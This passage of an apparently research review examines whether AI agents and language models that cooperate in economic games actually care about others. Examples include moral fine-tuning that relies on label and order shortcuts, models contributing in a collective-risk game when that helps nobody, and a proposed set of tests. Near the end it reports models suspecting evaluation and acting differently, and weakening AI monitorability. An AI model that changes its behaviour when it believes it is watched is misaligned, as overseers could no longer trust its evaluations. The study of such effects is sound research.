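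Further checks by Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models relied on superficial cues. When the researchers swapped the labels of the two actions, or listed the payoffs in a different order, the models' apparent morality reversed. An agent that chose actions for their effects on both players would have picked the action with the same payoffs as before, regardless of labels or order.

The utilitarian model's failure resembles that of the agent that ran past the coin. There are the same two doubts as in earlier cases about whether it counts as goal misgeneralization. First, "pick the action called cooperate" is hardly more of a goal than "act on odd rounds". Second, a model trained on a single set of payoffs may never have learned to use payoffs, which could make this a capability failure instead.

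An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, object that the long training and the similarity between the training and test games make it hard to show that the model generalized. The checks on labels and order make this objection more specific. The games differed in their payoffs but shared a format, so a rule that ignored payoffs could carry over between them. In a game that rewards the same action as the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model using such a rule would appear to be following a moral principle.

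A better design would vary the payoffs, labels and order throughout training, so that only the payoffs predicted the reward. In the test games, each candidate should predict a different action, with one action having the familiar label, another the familiar position, and so on. As in the prize game, the most direct test of concern for the partner would be to change the partner's payoffs while keeping the agent's own payoffs and the partner's strategy the same.

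### Moral dilemmas and market prices

An and Du tried to improve on matrix games by training models on written moral dilemmas, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die. Each dilemma offers two actions, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, labelled which one a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would choose. An and Du trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each theory on 119 dilemmas where the theories disagreed, then tested each copy on 50 others.

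They scored each copy by how closely its choices matched each theory, scaling the three scores to add up to 1. Utilitarian training raised the utilitarian score from 0.207 to 0.964. Deontological training raised the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657 by the halfway point, but the score then declined. Virtue ethics training did not improve the virtue ethics score, which started at 0.586.

These scores may exaggerate the change. The scaling uses exponentials, which can turn moderate differences in the underlying match into extreme scores. The utilitarian copy scored 0.964 on its own theory and 0.014 on deontology. If the scaling constant were 0.1, a difference of 0.42 in the underlying match would produce that gap. An and Du also report each copy's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training, so a score may be high partly by chance.

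Their own objection applies here too, since the training and test dilemmas come from one dataset and share a format. The order of the actions may again have given the model a shortcut. In the dilemmas they analysed, deontology favoured the first action 74.7 per cent of the time and utilitarianism 58.5 per cent. Only dilemmas where the two theories disagree can produce that difference, so in those the utilitarian answer was more often the second action. Unless the order was random in training, a preference for the second action would have earned some of the utilitarian reward. A more basic problem is that the model gives up nothing when it answers a hypothetical dilemma, whereas concern for others should show in choices that require it to give something up.

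Another approach is to test models on tasks that look quite unlike the training game. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) calculated the best choices under two explicit sets of preferences in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o to imitate the reasoning and the choices. The "rational" copy learned to maximise its own payoff, while the "moral" copy learned to weigh its own payoff against the Kantian question of what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

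The two copies also behaved differently in tasks far from the original game. Both approved of self-driving cars that save the greatest number of people, but the rational copy became less willing to buy one when family members would be the passengers at risk. The moral copy's answers stayed the same. The copies also acted as sellers in a market with two firms. When the prompt stressed competition, the rational copy charged the competitive price and the moral copy charged considerably less. When the prompt hinted at collusion, both charged more than the competitive price, but the moral copy still charged less than the rational one. The original GPT-4o charged the most under both prompts.

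This is wider transfer than in the matrix games, but the moral copy's low prices do not fit the preferences it was supposed to learn. A firm that considers what would happen if both firms charged its price should favour a high price, because the two firms earn the most together when they charge the monopoly price. Concern for the rival's profits should also favour a high price. The low prices would make sense if the moral copy took account of the customers, who were not players in the game, or if it had learned to prefer whatever sounds fair. Lu and colleagues could separate these explanations by giving the copies the same game as a two-player payoff table that does not mention prices or customers. A copy that had learned the Kantian preference should then choose the actions that correspond to high prices.

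## Language models that contribute when nothing is at stake

Language models often cooperate in economic games without being fine-tuned on those games. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five production models in a game where some contributions cannot help anyone, and most of the models made those contributions anyway. Cooperation in such games therefore may not be a sign of concern for others that the models picked up from human writing or from their training as helpful assistants.

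### A shared target and a risk of losing everything

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees what each player gave. If the pool reaches the target of 120 units by the end, all players keep whatever they did not contribute. If it falls short, the group faces a single lottery in which everyone loses all their remaining units with probability p. Contributions are never refunded. The fair share, an equal split of the target, is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

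The game comes from an experiment in which people played for euros. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that most of those groups missed the target, and that only about half reached it even when the risk was 90 per cent. Huynh and colleagues note that no group reached it when the risk was 10 per cent.

To see when the target is worth reaching, let X be the final size of the pool. The players hold 240 units between them, so on average the group keeps

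240 − X, if X is at least 120

(1 − p)(240 − X), if X is below 120

The first amount is largest at X = 120, where the group keeps 120 units. The second is largest at X = 0, where the group keeps 240(1 − p), because a pool that misses the target protects nothing. These maximums are equal at p = 1/2, so the group does best by contributing nothing when p is lower and exactly 120 units in total when p is higher.

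At most risk levels, a contribution is weak evidence about a player's motives. Suppose the other five players each give 20. The sixth keeps 20 for certain if it also gives 20, and 40(1 − p) on average if it gives nothing, so even a purely selfish player should give 20 when the risk p is above 1/2. Below 1/2, concern for others can lead to the same choice. A player that puts weight w on the others' payoffs values giving 20 at 20 + 100w and giving nothing at (1 − p)(40 + 100w). With w = 1, it should give 20 whenever p is above 1/7, although at risks below 1/2 the group would have done better if nobody had contributed.

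Two situations are more informative. The first is p = 0, where nobody can lose their savings. The second is when the outcome is settled, because the pool has already reached 120 or can no longer reach it. In both, a contribution reduces the giver's savings without affecting the other players, so the best choice is to give nothing, whatever the value of w and however much the player dislikes risk. A player that hated being better off than the others might still give up units to match them, but that would not benefit them either.

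### Contributions at zero risk

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and a non-reasoning version of Grok 4.20. In 550 games, six copies of one model played together at 11 risk levels from 0 to 1, with ten games per model at each level. Another 900 games repeated this setup at fewer risk levels, with changes to the prompt or the sampling, or with added questions about payoffs. In 1,000 games, one copy of a model played with five scripted partners, and in 1,500, two different models shared a group. The models made each decision in a separate call, with the rules and the full record of contributions in the prompt.

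The table shows the average number of units each copy gave over a whole game, out of 40.

| Model | Given at p = 0 | Range of averages, p = 0.1 to 1 | Games reaching the target, p = 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6–21.6 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.7–20.1 | 77% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.0–18.9 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 28.6–39.9 | 100% |

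Four of the five models gave about as much at zero risk as at other risks. In the clearest case, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, nearly every copy gave exactly 2 in every round at every risk level. This is the best a group can do from p = 1/2 upwards, so testing the model only at high risk would have shown perfect cooperation. At zero risk, the same behaviour cost each player half its savings without protecting anyone.

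GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing at zero risk and its fair share at every other level, whether the risk was 10 per cent or 90 per cent.

Success rates also don't show how much the groups wasted. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 both reached the target in every game, but the average expected payoff was 20.0 units for a copy of Gemini and 5.0 for a copy of Grok. Grok's groups typically reached the target of 120 units around the seventh round, and each copy then gave another 13 units on average.

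In an older study, *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) found a similar result. They had ten copies of GPT-3.5 decide how many tokens to put into a common pot, which was doubled and split equally, so each token returned only 0.2 to the giver. Contributions rose over the rounds, and they took this as a sign that the model put collective benefits ahead of self-interest. But when they varied the rate of return, GPT-3.5 gave similar amounts even at a rate of zero, which they attributed to a failure to understand the rules. That undermines their interpretation of the rising contributions. The models of 2026 are far more capable, so misunderstanding the rules is a less obvious explanation for their behavior.

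### What the prompt contributed

In Huynh and colleagues' study, most models gave at zero risk even when a neutral prompt described a shared account and a threshold. The basic prompt could have encouraged giving, because it described the pool as a "climate account", stated that the group "must" reach the target, and never specified what the players should want. A model might have responded as if its units served a good cause, as units did in the human experiment, where the money paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

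The basic prompt also hinted at the fair share twice, by mentioning an average of 2 per player per round and by using a contribution of 2 as an example. No model gave less when these hints were removed. Qwen3-235B went from about 18 units to about 35, and Grok 4.20 gave nearly everything it had. The hints seem to have limited how much these two models gave, rather than caused them to give. The amounts could still be quite sensitive to phrasing. One rewording that kept every rule and both hints cut Grok's average from 35.1 to 20.6 at the two risk levels tested.

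A stated goal had a much larger effect at zero risk. Huynh and colleagues began the neutral prompt with added text that included the sentence "The only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff."

| Model | Neutral prompt, p = 0 | Goal stated, p = 0 | Goal stated, p = 0.1 | Goal stated, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
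| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped contributing at zero risk, so they could evidently work out that contributions there were pointless. Their earlier contributions were therefore not a capability failure. Grok 4.20 barely changed, so a capability failure remains possible in its case.

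The sentence makes the goal both explicit and selfish, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Telling the players to maximise the group's total payoff instead would help, because at zero risk that goal also requires giving nothing. If the models stopped giving under that prompt too, making the goal explicit would be the more likely explanation.

When the risk is above zero, strong risk aversion is a plausible alternative to a fixed default as an explanation for contributions. At p = 0.1, a player chooses between 20 units for certain and a 0.9 probability of 40. The gamble has an expected value of 36, but the player may dislike the chance of ending up with nothing. Huynh and colleagues calculate how risk-averse a player must be to prefer the certain 20, using a standard measure of relative risk aversion on which 0 means indifference to risk. A value of at least 0.85 is enough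 at p = 0.1, and a value of 1 or more is enough at any positive risk. Risk aversion could therefore explain why Claude and Gemini kept giving their fair share at p = 0.1 even with a selfish goal. It cannot explain contributions at p = 0, where the choice is between a certain 20 and a certain 40.

### Correct answers and unchanged play

In 150 games with the basic prompt, Huynh and colleagues also asked one copy of the model in each group about the game, in separate calls that did not affect play. The main question was which of two outcomes gives the player the higher average payoff. In the first, the player gives 2 every round, the group reaches the target and the player ends with 20. In the second, the player gives nothing, the group misses the target and the player keeps 40 unless disaster strikes. The correct answer changes when the probability of disaster, p, is 1/2.

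Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84 per cent. When asked at p = 0.1 in the first half of the game, these three models answered 97 per cent of the time that giving nothing pays more. The copies that gave those answers still contributed an average of 20.1 units at p = 0.1, almost as much as the 20.3 units at p = 0.9. Qwen3-235B always answered that giving nothing pays more, but gave 18 units in every game where it was asked.

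This gap is less conclusive than the contributions at zero risk. A strongly risk-averse player could answer the question about averages correctly and still prefer the certain 20. The question also gives the group's result in each case, but a player has to predict it. Huynh and colleagues did not ask the question at p = 0, where a correct answer followed by a contribution would have been much harder to explain.

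Researchers who study people have a similar problem. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that most participants were confused about their payoffs when they played with computerised groupmates, and concludes that apparent altruism in such games mostly comes from confused but self-interested players. That conclusion is still disputed. A later study made participants pass a quiz first and found that at most 4 per cent misunderstood the game. But *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) points out that 74 per cent of participants in one of that study's experiments got a different comprehension question wrong. A correct answer to one question is therefore limited evidence that a player, human or not, understands how its contributions affect payoffs.

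### Giving after the outcome is settled

For the second test, Huynh and colleagues put one model with five scripted partners. If the partners always give 0, the model cannot reach the target, since one player can add at most 40. If they always give 4, they reach the target on their own by the end of the sixth round. In both cases the best response is to give nothing from the start, but no model did this in any of the 500 games. The models did not know that their partners followed a script, so giving early could have been a reasonable way to encourage them or to find out what they would do. Those reasons no longer applied once the outcome was settled, usually after round six, yet models still gave.

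The table shows the average units given per game before and after that point.

| Model | Before, partners give 0 | Before, partners give 4 | After, partners give 0 | After, partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

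Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept giving large amounts. Some of this could be poor arithmetic, because the prompt listed every past contribution but not the running total. Other models could work out the total, and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually stopped once the pool reached 120. Showing Qwen and Grok the total would be a simple way to distinguish a calculation error from a habit of giving. The zero-risk test avoids this problem because players don't need the total to see that nothing can go wrong.

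The columns for giving before settlement also provide a rough check for reciprocity. The models did respond to their partners, but only Claude Haiku 4.5 gave more to generous partners than to those who gave nothing. The other four models gave less.

Claude and Gemini gave at zero risk but stopped once the target was reached or out of reach. This fits an aim of reaching the target better than one of protecting savings. The rule "give 2 until the target is reached or out of reach, then give 0" predicted 99 per cent of Gemini's decisions and 86 per cent of Claude's across all games with the basic prompt. Huynh and colleagues also fitted decision trees to each model's moves and found that leaving out the risk level hardly changed the trees' accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the trees could use the player's previous move, and for GPT-5.6 Luna a 0 in an early round already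 suggests that the risk is zero.

### One missing payment

Copies of Qwen3-235B, by contrast, usually gave 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so their groups typically finished at 108. Every one of these groups would have reached the target if each copy had repeated its ninth-round contribution. Across all games with the basic prompt, Qwen skipped its last contribution 93 per cent of the time, both when the group needed it and when the others' fair shares would have been enough.

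In mixed groups, this habit could lower the payoffs of players who had not changed their own behavior. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but five copies with one Qwen3-235B reached it in only 11 of 30 games. At p = 0.9, the expected payoff of a Gemini copy fell from 20 to 9.2 units. Qwen's expected payoff was 9.5 units, only 0.3 more than its partners' and less than half of what one more contribution of 2 units would have secured. Neither selfishness nor concern for others explains that choice well.

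Groups of five copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 and one Qwen reached the target in all 30 games, because Claude tends to give slightly more than its fair share. Of the mixed groups containing Qwen, 323 failed. If each Qwen that gave 0 in the last round had given 2 instead, and all other moves had stayed the same, 92 per cent of these groups would have reached the target.

GPT-5.6 Luna also skipped last payments, but more selectively. It gave nothing in the last round in 2 per cent of cases where the group needed its payment to reach the target, and in 53 per cent of cases where the other players' fair shares would have been enough. When all six players were copies of Luna, several could skip at once, so groups that were ahead of schedule before the last round reached the target 27 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for groups exactly on schedule. These failures look like what happens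 when self-interested players each rely on someone else to pay.

Scores within a group can also favour the wrong model. Two players in the same game face the same pool and the same lottery, so whichever gives less has the higher expected payoff, even if its choice makes the group miss the target. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents tend to copy whichever model earns more. In a population of six, all in one group, Qwen3-235B did best at every risk level they examined. At p = 0.9, the selected populations reached the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a model picked at random. In populations of 30 that formed groups at random, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite became dominant at p = 0.5 and 0.9. These winners depended on which models were available, and under weak selection no model clearly dominated the small population.

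### A default without a training reward

Unlike the models trained to cooperate in the previous section, none of these models was fine-tuned on this game for the study. There is no training reward to compare their behaviour with, so the results do not show reinforcement learning going wrong, and it would be a stretch to call them goal misgeneralization. They do show that a default of contributing can look like a cooperative disposition. Gemini contributed as much at zero risk as at high risk, so the transfer of a cooperative-looking action is not enough to establish concern for others; the action must also stop when it no longer benefits them.

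The source of the default is unknown. Huynh and colleagues suggest that an equal split may be an obvious solution that models reconstruct from the target, or that training after the initial stage encourages models to contribute their share unless told otherwise. Their data cover only the models' choices, which is not enough to test either idea.

The evidence comes from one game, played in English ten times per condition. Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the selfish goal, and only with copies of the same model. They chose models that developers might deploy in large numbers, which are mostly smaller or faster ones. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), for instance, presents Luna as the cheapest model in a family of three. The prompt asked only for a decision, which gave the models little encouragement to reason first. In the older experiment by Huang and colleagues, asking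 GPT-3.5 to think step by step made it contribute less to the common pot, so larger models with more room to reason might well do better on both tests.

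## What the cases share, and what a score from one environment can show

The table below collects the main cases. The third column covers whether the agents could still act effectively after the change, and the last column gives the explanations that the evidence does not rule out.

| Case | What changed | Did competence survive? | Explanations that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following an expert between spheres | The partner led the wrong way | Movement did; finding the order alone is doubtful | A habit of imitation, or a missing skill |
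| Dual Destination, after self-play | Partner | Partly | Clashing conventions, unfamiliar states |
| Overcooked | Partner, kitchen | Partly with new partners, probably not in new kitchens | Clashing conventions, capability failure |
| Producers and free-riders on a ring | Partners, and an edit to the left–right preference | Yes | A shared habit of direction |
| Honey-Jar Game | Only the measure | The agents never learned to take turns | Too little training, or rewards that came too late |
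| Clean Up, prosocial agents | Partners | Unclear | Fixed roles, a missing skill, or bots that ate the gains |
| Trust-and-Split and similar games, Advantage Alignment | Partner | Yes | Self-interested reciprocity |
| Red-Black Game, then Sugarscape | The whole game | Yes | Self-interest, a readiness to agree, or concern for others |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with moral rewards | Payoffs, labels and order | Unclear | A habit tied to labels or positions, or a missing skill |
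| Collective-risk game | Risk, partners and prompt | Yes for some models | A default of contributing, or an aim of reaching the target |

In most of these cases the agents kept part of their skill. Where they had learned in the game itself, the failure often came from a fact about the other players that had stayed constant in training. The expert always knew the order, the partner always went down, or, probably, somebody else always cleaned the river. A policy that assumed this fact earned as much as one that checked it, so training did not reward checking.

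No case establishes that the agents were concerned for others. The closest evidence is that bots in Melting Pot earned more alongside prosocial agents and that fine-tuned models traded more in Sugarscape. But the bots could have earned more simply because the agents picked apples slowly and left more for them, and trading kept the models themselves alive.

### Shared payoffs and separate payoffs

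Selfishness can explain a failure only when the players have separate payoffs, as they do in Clean Up and Trust-and-Split. It can't explain failures in games such as Dual Destination and Overcooked, where the players share a reward.

An experimenter could use this difference by having the same agents play two versions of a game. In the first, every agent receives the group's average payoff, and in the second, each receives only its own. Agents that fail in both versions probably lack a skill or a common convention. If they fail only in the second, self-interest is the better explanation. The comparison works only if the agents know which payoffs apply.

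### Learned habits and inherited defaults

Agents that start out acting at random get all their habits from their training environment. Researchers can look up what stayed constant there, vary it and retrain the agents, as Jha and colleagues did when they moved the goals in Dual Destination.

A production language model already has habits when an experimenter gives it a game. In the collective-risk game, Huynh and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a model's contributions was due to its partners and how much to the risk of disaster. With partners that always gave 0, 2 or 4 units, the type of partner accounted for 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in four of the five models. Risk, including its interaction with the type of partner, accounted for at most 5 per cent. For a player that always made the best response, risk would have accounted for half.

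The models played exactly optimally in only 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners. In all 186, the best response was the fair share, which is roughly what most of the models gave by default. An experimenter who had run only those games would have concluded that the models respond well to incentives.

Further training can also remove a model's inherited defaults. When Piche and colleagues trained each model on its own payoffs, the models cooperated to some extent at first and then stopped. A test of one version of a model is therefore weak evidence about the next, especially if the developer has since trained the model to pursue a goal of its own.

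### Why more episodes do not help

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies under every distribution of situations used in training. An agent that behaves optimally there could have either objective. The paper proves that training in such an environment can result in goal misgeneralization.

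The prize game meets this condition if the caring agent's weight w is slightly below 1. In training, taking turns is then the only optimal policy for both the caring agent and the far-sighted selfish one.

Bayes' rule shows what this means for an observer:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | caring) / P(evidence | selfish)

Both agents alternate in training, so the last fraction is 1, and even a million rounds of alternation leave the odds unchanged. The observer becomes very sure that the agent alternates but learns nothing about why it does.

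Test 2 of the prize game, where the prize is worth 1 to the learner and 10 to the partner and the partner can no longer retaliate, does provide evidence. Suppose the observer starts with equal probabilities for a caring, a selfish and a habit-driven agent. Allowing for mistakes, these leave the prize with probability 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 in each round, independently of earlier rounds. (The original habit-driven agent took the prize on odd rounds, and the random version here keeps the calculation short.) If the learner leaves nine prizes out of ten, the probability of any particular record of this kind is

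caring: 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.0387

selfish: 0.1⁹ × 0.9 ≈ 0.0000000009

habit-driven: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098

The probability that the agent is the caring one is 0.0387 divided by the sum of all three, or about 0.975.

This figure depends heavily on the assumptions. A trained network that gets the same input each round may repeat its choice. If each agent repeated its first choice, ten prizes left in a row would be no more informative than one, and the probability would be 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.6. The starting probabilities matter too. If the observer had given the caring agent only 1 per cent and split the rest equally between the other two, the original calculation would give about 44 per cent.

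Leaving out a candidate can be worse. Suppose a fourth agent takes turns when the prize is worth the same to both players and always yields when the values differ. It earned full reward in training, where the values were always equal. In Test 2 it leaves the prize with probability 0.9, like the caring agent. If all four candidates start with probability one quarter and the tested agent leaves the prize in nine of ten rounds, the caring agent and the yielding agent each end up with probability of about 0.494. More rounds of the same test can bring both closer to 0.5 but can never separate them.

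Swapping the values would distinguish the caring agent from the yielding agent. If the prize is worth 10 to the learner and 1 to the partner, the caring agent should take it and the yielding agent should still leave it. If the learner took the prize in nine of ten rounds, the probability that it is the caring agent would rise to about 0.999. But a fifth agent might leave the prize whenever the partner's number is larger than its own, and this agent would pass both tests. To detect it, the experimenter could go back to values of 1 and 10 but make the partner unable to collect the prize, so that leaving it helps nobody.

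| Values to learner and partner, without retaliation | Caring (w = 1) | Selfish | Yields if values differ | Yields to the larger number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | Leaves | Takes | Leaves | Leaves |
| 10 and 1 | Takes | Takes | Leaves | Takes |
| 1 and 10, but the partner cannot collect | Takes | Takes | Leaves | Leaves |

No finite set of tests can exclude every unintended rule, because a rule that just lists the right answer to each test would pass them all. The practical aim is to exclude the rules that agents are likely to learn, and the earlier cases are a good guide to those.

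Researchers who study people also struggle to list the candidates. Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026) report in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier attempts to sort players of public-goods games into types left up to 32 per cent of them in groups such as "confused" or "others". They analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people with a model in which players can switch between cooperative and defecting intentions, and classed 21.4 per cent as "Switchers", who frequently reversed their intentions. A Switcher in a cooperative phase could easily leave nine prizes out of ten, and the calculation above would then give the wrong answer with high confidence.

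### A minimum set of tests

The cases suggest at least six tests, each aimed at a different explanation.

| Test | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| New partners | A convention or division of labour that works only with the training group |
| New layouts | A habit tied to places or routes |
| Changed stakes for others, with the agent's own payoffs fixed | Pure self-interest, and habits that ignore what others gain |
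| No chance of retaliation | Cooperation that depends on future reward or punishment |
| Actions that help nobody | A default of giving or yielding |
| A separate check of competence | Lack of skill as the cause of either failure or apparent restraint |

New partners should include different kinds of agents as well as agents from other training runs. Separately trained copies may all have learned the same convention, and testing only with cooperative partners cannot show what an agent does when someone exploits it. Partners can also change a measurement when the agent itself has not changed. When only the free-riders learned on Zhang and Zhao's ring, the producers kept moving at random, yet the correlation between the number of producers on a patch and the patch's resource level rose from 0.32 to 0.61. An observer might have thought that the producers had learned to find rich patches.

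Language models that cooperate well with fixed co-players can cooperate badly when their co-players keep changing. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play each other in four social dilemmas and told them to maximise their own points. Each round had a 0.8 chance of being followed by another. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.587 when they kept the same co-players. The average fell to 0.321 when co-players changed every round, although the models could see their new co-players' recent record, and to 0.227 when that record also covered the co-players' earlier partners.

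Self-interest does not require this drop. In the study's Prisoner's Dilemma, where R = 2, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, suppose a single defection makes the partner defect for good. If the probability of another round is δ, cooperating is worth 2/(1 − δ) and defecting is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ), so a selfish player should cooperate when δ is at least 1/2. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can also be rational with changing co-players if further rounds are likely enough. But on average, their models cooperated less with strangers who had just cooperated than with strangers who had no record yet. The averages are imprecise, with a margin of about 0.14 on the first two, but they are a good reason to test reciprocity with more than one arrangement of partners.

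For simple strategies, researchers can test every possible sequence of partners' moves. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to describe a strategy and then turn it into code. In a four-player game, zero to three of the other players can cooperate, so each round has four possible outcomes. Over seven rounds, a strategy can face 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁶ = 5,461 different histories, and Willis and colleagues ran each program on all of them. The results therefore don't depend on a choice of test partners, but they cover only one game with one set of payoffs.

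New layouts can include new social settings as well as new maps. Concordia is a simulator in which language models play characters in a written story. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest in which 25 teams wrote code around the same small model, Gemma 2. The teams could practise on public scenarios, such as haggling over fruit or organising a strike. The organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-out scenarios that changed the time, the place and the number of players.

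The agents averaged 0.426 in the held-out scenarios, on a scale where 0 is the worst possible score in each scenario and 1 is the best. Multiple participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, which Smith and colleagues think may be a sign of overfitting. Today's models are far stronger, so the average is out of date, but teams can still fit their code too closely to the scenarios they practise on. In most of the scenarios, an agent could reach its own goal only in ways that also benefited others, so a competent selfish agent could have scored as well as a caring one. A good result on held-out scenarios of this kind would show that an agent can cooperate flexibly, which is valuable, but not that it cares about others.

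The number of new settings also matters. Brown and Young tested each of their single-agent training procedures in more than 250 new environments, so they could look for patterns in what the agents preferred. Most of the cooperation studies used far fewer.

Changing only the stakes for others is the most direct test of concern for them, because it gives a selfish agent no reason to change its choice. None of the cases includes a clear test of this kind, since the attempt in Clean Up, which made apples more valuable for two players, was inconclusive.

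CoopEval also tests the models without any chance of retaliation, by having them play each dilemma only once. The average fell to 0.072. All the newer models defected almost every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The cooperation in repeated play therefore depended on the prospect of future rounds. However, the models were told to maximise their own points, so this does not show how they would treat a partner without that instruction. A fair test of a model's default behaviour would leave the goal open, as the basic prompt in the collective-risk game did.

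One test is whether an agent still gives when giving helps nobody. Most of the models in the collective-risk game failed it, because they contributed at zero risk. Ideally, other players should not be able to see the agent's choice, because it might give to build a reputation for generosity. Passing shows only that an agent avoids waste, so this test has to accompany one in which giving does help somebody.

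Competence has to be checked whether an agent scores well or badly, because a lack of skill can make it seem more or less cooperative than it is. An agent that cannot find the pot may look uncooperative, while one that is too slow to strip an orchard may look restrained. Gessler and colleagues concluded that Overcooked is unsuitable as a benchmark for coordination with strangers, because most of the failures came from states the agents had not practised. Researchers can check competence by placing the agent in the new setting with a scripted partner that makes the task easy. They can also compare the agent with random play, though Papadopoulos and colleagues say earlier studies of turn-taking did not consistently report this baseline.

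An agent can also pass each test separately and fail when two things change at once, as some agents did in the foraging game when both the goals and the partner were new. Each of the first five tests involves a change that an experimenter can include or leave out, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Testing them all is feasible for a language model in a text game, although the experimenter would need to repeat the competence check for each combination the model fails.

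Language models also often suspect that they are being tested, which could affect any of these results. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites signs that this suspicion shaped a choice in 43 per cent of Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

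### Measuring one property at a time

Some researchers in cooperative AI have proposed measuring separate properties of an agent instead of its play in whole dilemmas. These properties include altruism, patience, trustworthiness, the ability to predict others, and how easily others can exploit the agent. One line of work would use many different tasks to measure how strongly an agent shows each property. Another would find out how each property affects the results when agents interact.

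The main argument for this approach is that the same move in a dilemma can have several causes. A language model may cooperate because it is altruistic, because it plans badly, or because it recognises a famous game from its training data. Separate measurements also make it easier to distinguish what an agent can do from what it tends to do.

In the prize game, for example, whether an agent takes turns in training depends on its weight w on the partner's payoff and on its discount factor γ. An experimenter could estimate γ without any partner, by offering the agent a choice between a small prize now and a larger one later. The changed-stakes test would give w. An agent with w = 0 and γ = 0.9 should take turns as long as the partner can retaliate and stop when the partner cannot. An agent with w = 0 and γ = 0.5 should not take turns, because γ is below the threshold of about 0.68. If an agent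 does not behave as predicted, it is probably following a habit, or one of the estimates is wrong.

The Concordia contest took a step in this direction. Before it began, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it would require. Expected scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or following conventions. Smith and colleagues then estimated each agent's skills from its pattern of scores, and found that persuasion was the main difference between the best agents and a simple baseline agent.

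This approach depends on choosing the right properties to measure. Few researchers would have thought to measure whether an agent pays for nine rounds and skips the tenth, yet Qwen3-235B's habit of doing so made many groups in the collective-risk game miss their target. Properties of individuals may also fail to predict what a group does. In Clean Up, for example, agents with the same generous rewards split into eaters and cleaners. Whole dilemmas therefore remain useful as a check. Researchers can predict a game's result from the separate measurements, then run the game to test the prediction.

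### When a habit is good enough

Someone who uses an agent may not care why it cooperates, as long as it does. If the conditions of use closely match those of the test, a habit of cooperating can give the same results as concern for others. For example, in a collective-risk game where the risk is always high, a group of models that understood the risk could not do better than copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite making near-fixed payments.

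A fixed rule may also be easier to check. Willis and colleagues point out that developers can read a strategy written as code, test it and reject it before anyone uses it. A network's concern for others would be much harder to inspect.

The expected loss from a bad habit is small if the situations that expose it are rare. If one prize game in a thousand is like Test 2, the selfish policy loses an average of only 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in each of those games the partner gets nothing, and in some uses a single failure of that size would be unacceptable.

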